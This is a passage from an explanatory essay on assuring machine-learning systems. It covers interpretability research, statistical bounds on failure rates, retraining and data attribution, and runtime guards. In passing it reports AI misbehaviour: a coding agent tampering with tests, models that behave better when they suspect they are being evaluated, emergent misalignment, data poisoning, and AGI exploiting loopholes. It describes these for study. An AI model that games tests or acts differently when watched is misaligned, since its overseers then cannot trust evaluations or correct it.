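The difficulty is thinking of a test that separates the possible explanations for a behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the coin was next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the end might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell these explanations apart, even though the game has very few objects.

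### Looking for the responsible part

KAOS engineers refine a goal until they can assign it to one agent, but nobody assigns goals to the parts of a neural network. In CoinRun, the part of the model that chose actions and the part that predicted reward learned different proxies for the coin. Interpretability researchers try to work out after training what each part does. If they succeed, their findings could replace some of the missing trace links.

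The natural place to start tracing a behaviour is the neuron, a unit that computes a number, its activation, from its inputs and passes it on. Many researchers stopped analysing individual neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a longer list of simpler features. Errors in this translation carry over into any trace that relies on it.

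Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures are related ideas that grew from one another. For instance, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

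*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" both times. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

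The two results measure different things, and neither shows that a neuron serves only one function in every situation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one thing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be broadly right, because researchers could know what most neurons detect without knowing how they combine to produce an action.

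Knowing what a neuron represents also does not show that it is responsible for a given behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Ordinary predictions involve many neurons too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's specialised sections with only a 2.9% increase in loss, a measure of its prediction error. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit on increased loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, no auditor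 could read that many labels for every token.

An investigator with a specific question may need to examine far fewer parts of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders do. The researchers could therefore trace circuits without first training a second model. A circuit is a group of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. For the coding agent, it might show whether the failing test or the user's request had more influence on an edit.

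Any such finding needs a comparison, because several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty.

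Tigges and colleagues report that written descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will activate in a passage, when the comparison is random text. The choice of comparison matters because a passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from a random one but harder to tell from one about Utah. The descriptions also passed a stricter test, in which the researchers switched off neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

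Interpretability is more useful for investigating particular failures than for assigning every goal to a part of the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a truthful description, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

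*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in the same direction at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly at breaking networks down completely into understandable components, but now puts more effort into monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If this work succeeds, an investigator could find out why the coding agent restored the old sales tax, but would still need a trace link to find out which rule the developers had meant it to follow.

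### When satisfaction is a matter of probability

In the satisfaction argument, a machine either meets S or does not. For a learned part, developers can usually offer only a failure rate measured in tests, which is why Berry's version of S consists of measures and thresholds. Van Lamsweerde's ambulance calculation suggests that the argument can survive this change, and the basic rule is simple. If D and S together guarantee R, then R can fail only when D is false or the machine violates S, so

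P(R fails) ≤ P(D is false) + P(S is violated)

If D is false in at most 2% of tasks and the machine violates S in at most 1%, R fails in at most 3%. These limits also add up in a goal tree, so if each of ten subgoals fails in at most 1% of tasks, the parent goal could fail in up to 10%.

Developers then need to find the numbers. Suppose the coding agent completes n test tasks without once tampering with a test. If its true tampering rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

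(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Developers who see no failures in 300 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

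The last row uses a target that Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example for critical systems. Aircraft engineers can't reach it by testing alone, so they also rely on understanding how the system works. AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, which makes a million short tasks practical. Even so, the bound holds only if the trials meet several conditions:

- **They are independent.** Suppose developers run 100 tasks 30 times each. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, they have 100 separate trials instead of 3,000, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.
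- **They represent actual use.** A clean record on requests with correct tests gives no bound for requests with out-of-date ones.
- **The checker notices every failure.** If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- **The model stays the same.** If developers find a failure and retrain the model, they have to start counting again.

Unlike an aircraft part, a language model can undermine the second condition by behaving better when it expects a test. In that case, even a million trials without a failure would show only how it behaves when it expects a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Developers can make tests more realistic or sample real tasks after release, but in the second case any failures would affect users.

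The scenario search that Bennaceur and colleagues used favours collisions, so the share of its scenarios that end in a collision cannot be used to estimate the collision rate on real roads.

### Retraining and the missing link to the data

Changes to conventional software sometimes have unexpected side effects, but trace links give engineers a list of places to check first. Retraining adjusts weights that a neural network uses for many purposes at once, so engineers have no comparable list.

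In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals. Some of these models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more widely. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap found that retraining reused functions neurons already had. This may help explain the side effects, since strengthening a function for one task could also affect other tasks that use it. The comparison helped auditors find hidden behaviours, so it could also help developers decide what to test after retraining.

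Retraining can also change less than developers intended. Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had retrained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the retraining methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers who recorded such a repair as "knowledge removed" would create a false trace link, and anyone who relied on it might leave out other safeguards.

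The practical response is to rerun every important test after each round of training. This catches side effects that the tests cover, but it is expensive, and tests written for the old model may miss new problems.

Data attribution tries to trace an output back to the training examples responsible for it. In principle, developers could measure an example's influence by retraining the model without it and comparing the results. Doing this for millions of examples is impractical, so researchers estimate the influence from the trained model instead. Influence functions, for instance, calculate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training.

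Even exact measurements would not divide the credit neatly. Suppose two examples, A and B, each teach the coding agent to report an out-of-date test. These are invented results:

| Training data includes | Out-of-date tests reported |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 10% |
| A only | 80% |
| B only | 80% |
| Both | 80% |

Removing only A or only B from the full data doesn't change the reporting rate, so each example gets an influence of zero, although together they raise the rate by 70 percentage points. If the agent needed both examples to learn the lesson, each would get an influence of 70 points, for a total of 140.

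Training examples that look harmless can change the effect of others. Clarke and colleagues reported in November 2026 that poisoned data can have a stronger effect when mixed with clean data. Inspecting each example separately would not reveal this.

Attribution is still useful for choosing which examples to investigate, and developers can then test a whole group of them together. They could train one small model with all the examples for a particular clause and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the difference in behaviour is larger than the ordinary variation that D'Amour and colleagues describe. This would give developers a trace link between a group of data and a behaviour, although the link might not hold for a larger model.

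### Guarding the model or understanding it

One response to these problems is to accept that the model will remain partly opaque and specify the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this for components that offer only weak assurance. They say that methods such as random testing and attempts to provoke failures give very low confidence by themselves, and they compare fixing a model by retraining it to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would instead add a guard, a simpler, well-understood component that checks the model's behaviour while it runs.

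A guard can be much simpler than the system it protects. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling the core in detail. The online shop could similarly put a program between its coding agent and its customer database that blocks any command to delete records. Engineers could refine "no customer records are lost" into a rule for that program, make the program responsible for enforcing it, and trace the rule to the program's code. The cautious brake controller in Bennaceur and colleagues' experiments likewise reduced collisions without changing the detector.

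A guard works best when a result is easier to check than to produce. A program can recognise a delete command, but it cannot easily determine whether a new discount rule is what the owner wanted. The guard also depends on its own domain assumptions, for example that the agent has no other route to the database.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that guards and testing will not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It draws on the author's years at an engineering firm whose staff built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not try the sensor there in advance, but they knew what it had to do and under what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its components. Their tests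 produced measurements to compare with those predictions, not just a pass or fail, so any mismatch could reveal something the models had left out.

The essay argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company, since much of the AGI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. It is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in different applications and how much error is acceptable. The essay argues that even a list of what the AGI must not do would not help. An AGI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and if developers could make it follow their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. The essay concludes that a useful specification would probably describe the system's motivations or disposition, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to verify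 one.

Even people who mean well need to know whether a shop allows refunds after 30 days, and a detailed specification can include such rules. The argument about lists therefore doesn't fully hold for present systems. One commenter on the essay observed that current language models seem relatively easy to align with detailed specifications. But as the essay argues, a longer document doesn't give developers a stronger reason to believe the model will follow it.

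Other commenters defended more modest uses of engineering. One suggested making single, narrow operations 99.99% reliable, as carmakers do with parts of a vehicle. Another, citing Leveson's methods, proposed specifying the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, instead of everything the system should do. The essay's author replied that reliability differs from robustness. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain, and extending the track results to rain requires understanding the car.

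A third suggestion was redundancy, because engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If an agent makes a serious error in one task in 1,000 and an independent checker misses one error in 1,000, an error gets through once in a million tasks. But if the checker is a copy of the agent's model and misses one error in ten, an error gets through once in 10,000 tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using components that different teams developed separately, but warn that engineers still cannot assume the components' failures are independent.

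Developers therefore need to understand a system better the more its actual use will differ from the tests and the harder its mistakes are to undo. The shop can try its coding agent on a copy of the checkout, restrict its access and restore the previous version if something goes wrong, so a statistical bound and a well-understood guard may be enough. An AGI running a company would face conditions that nobody could test in advance and might do permanent harm, so passing its tests would be little reason to trust it without an explanation of why it should keep behaving well.
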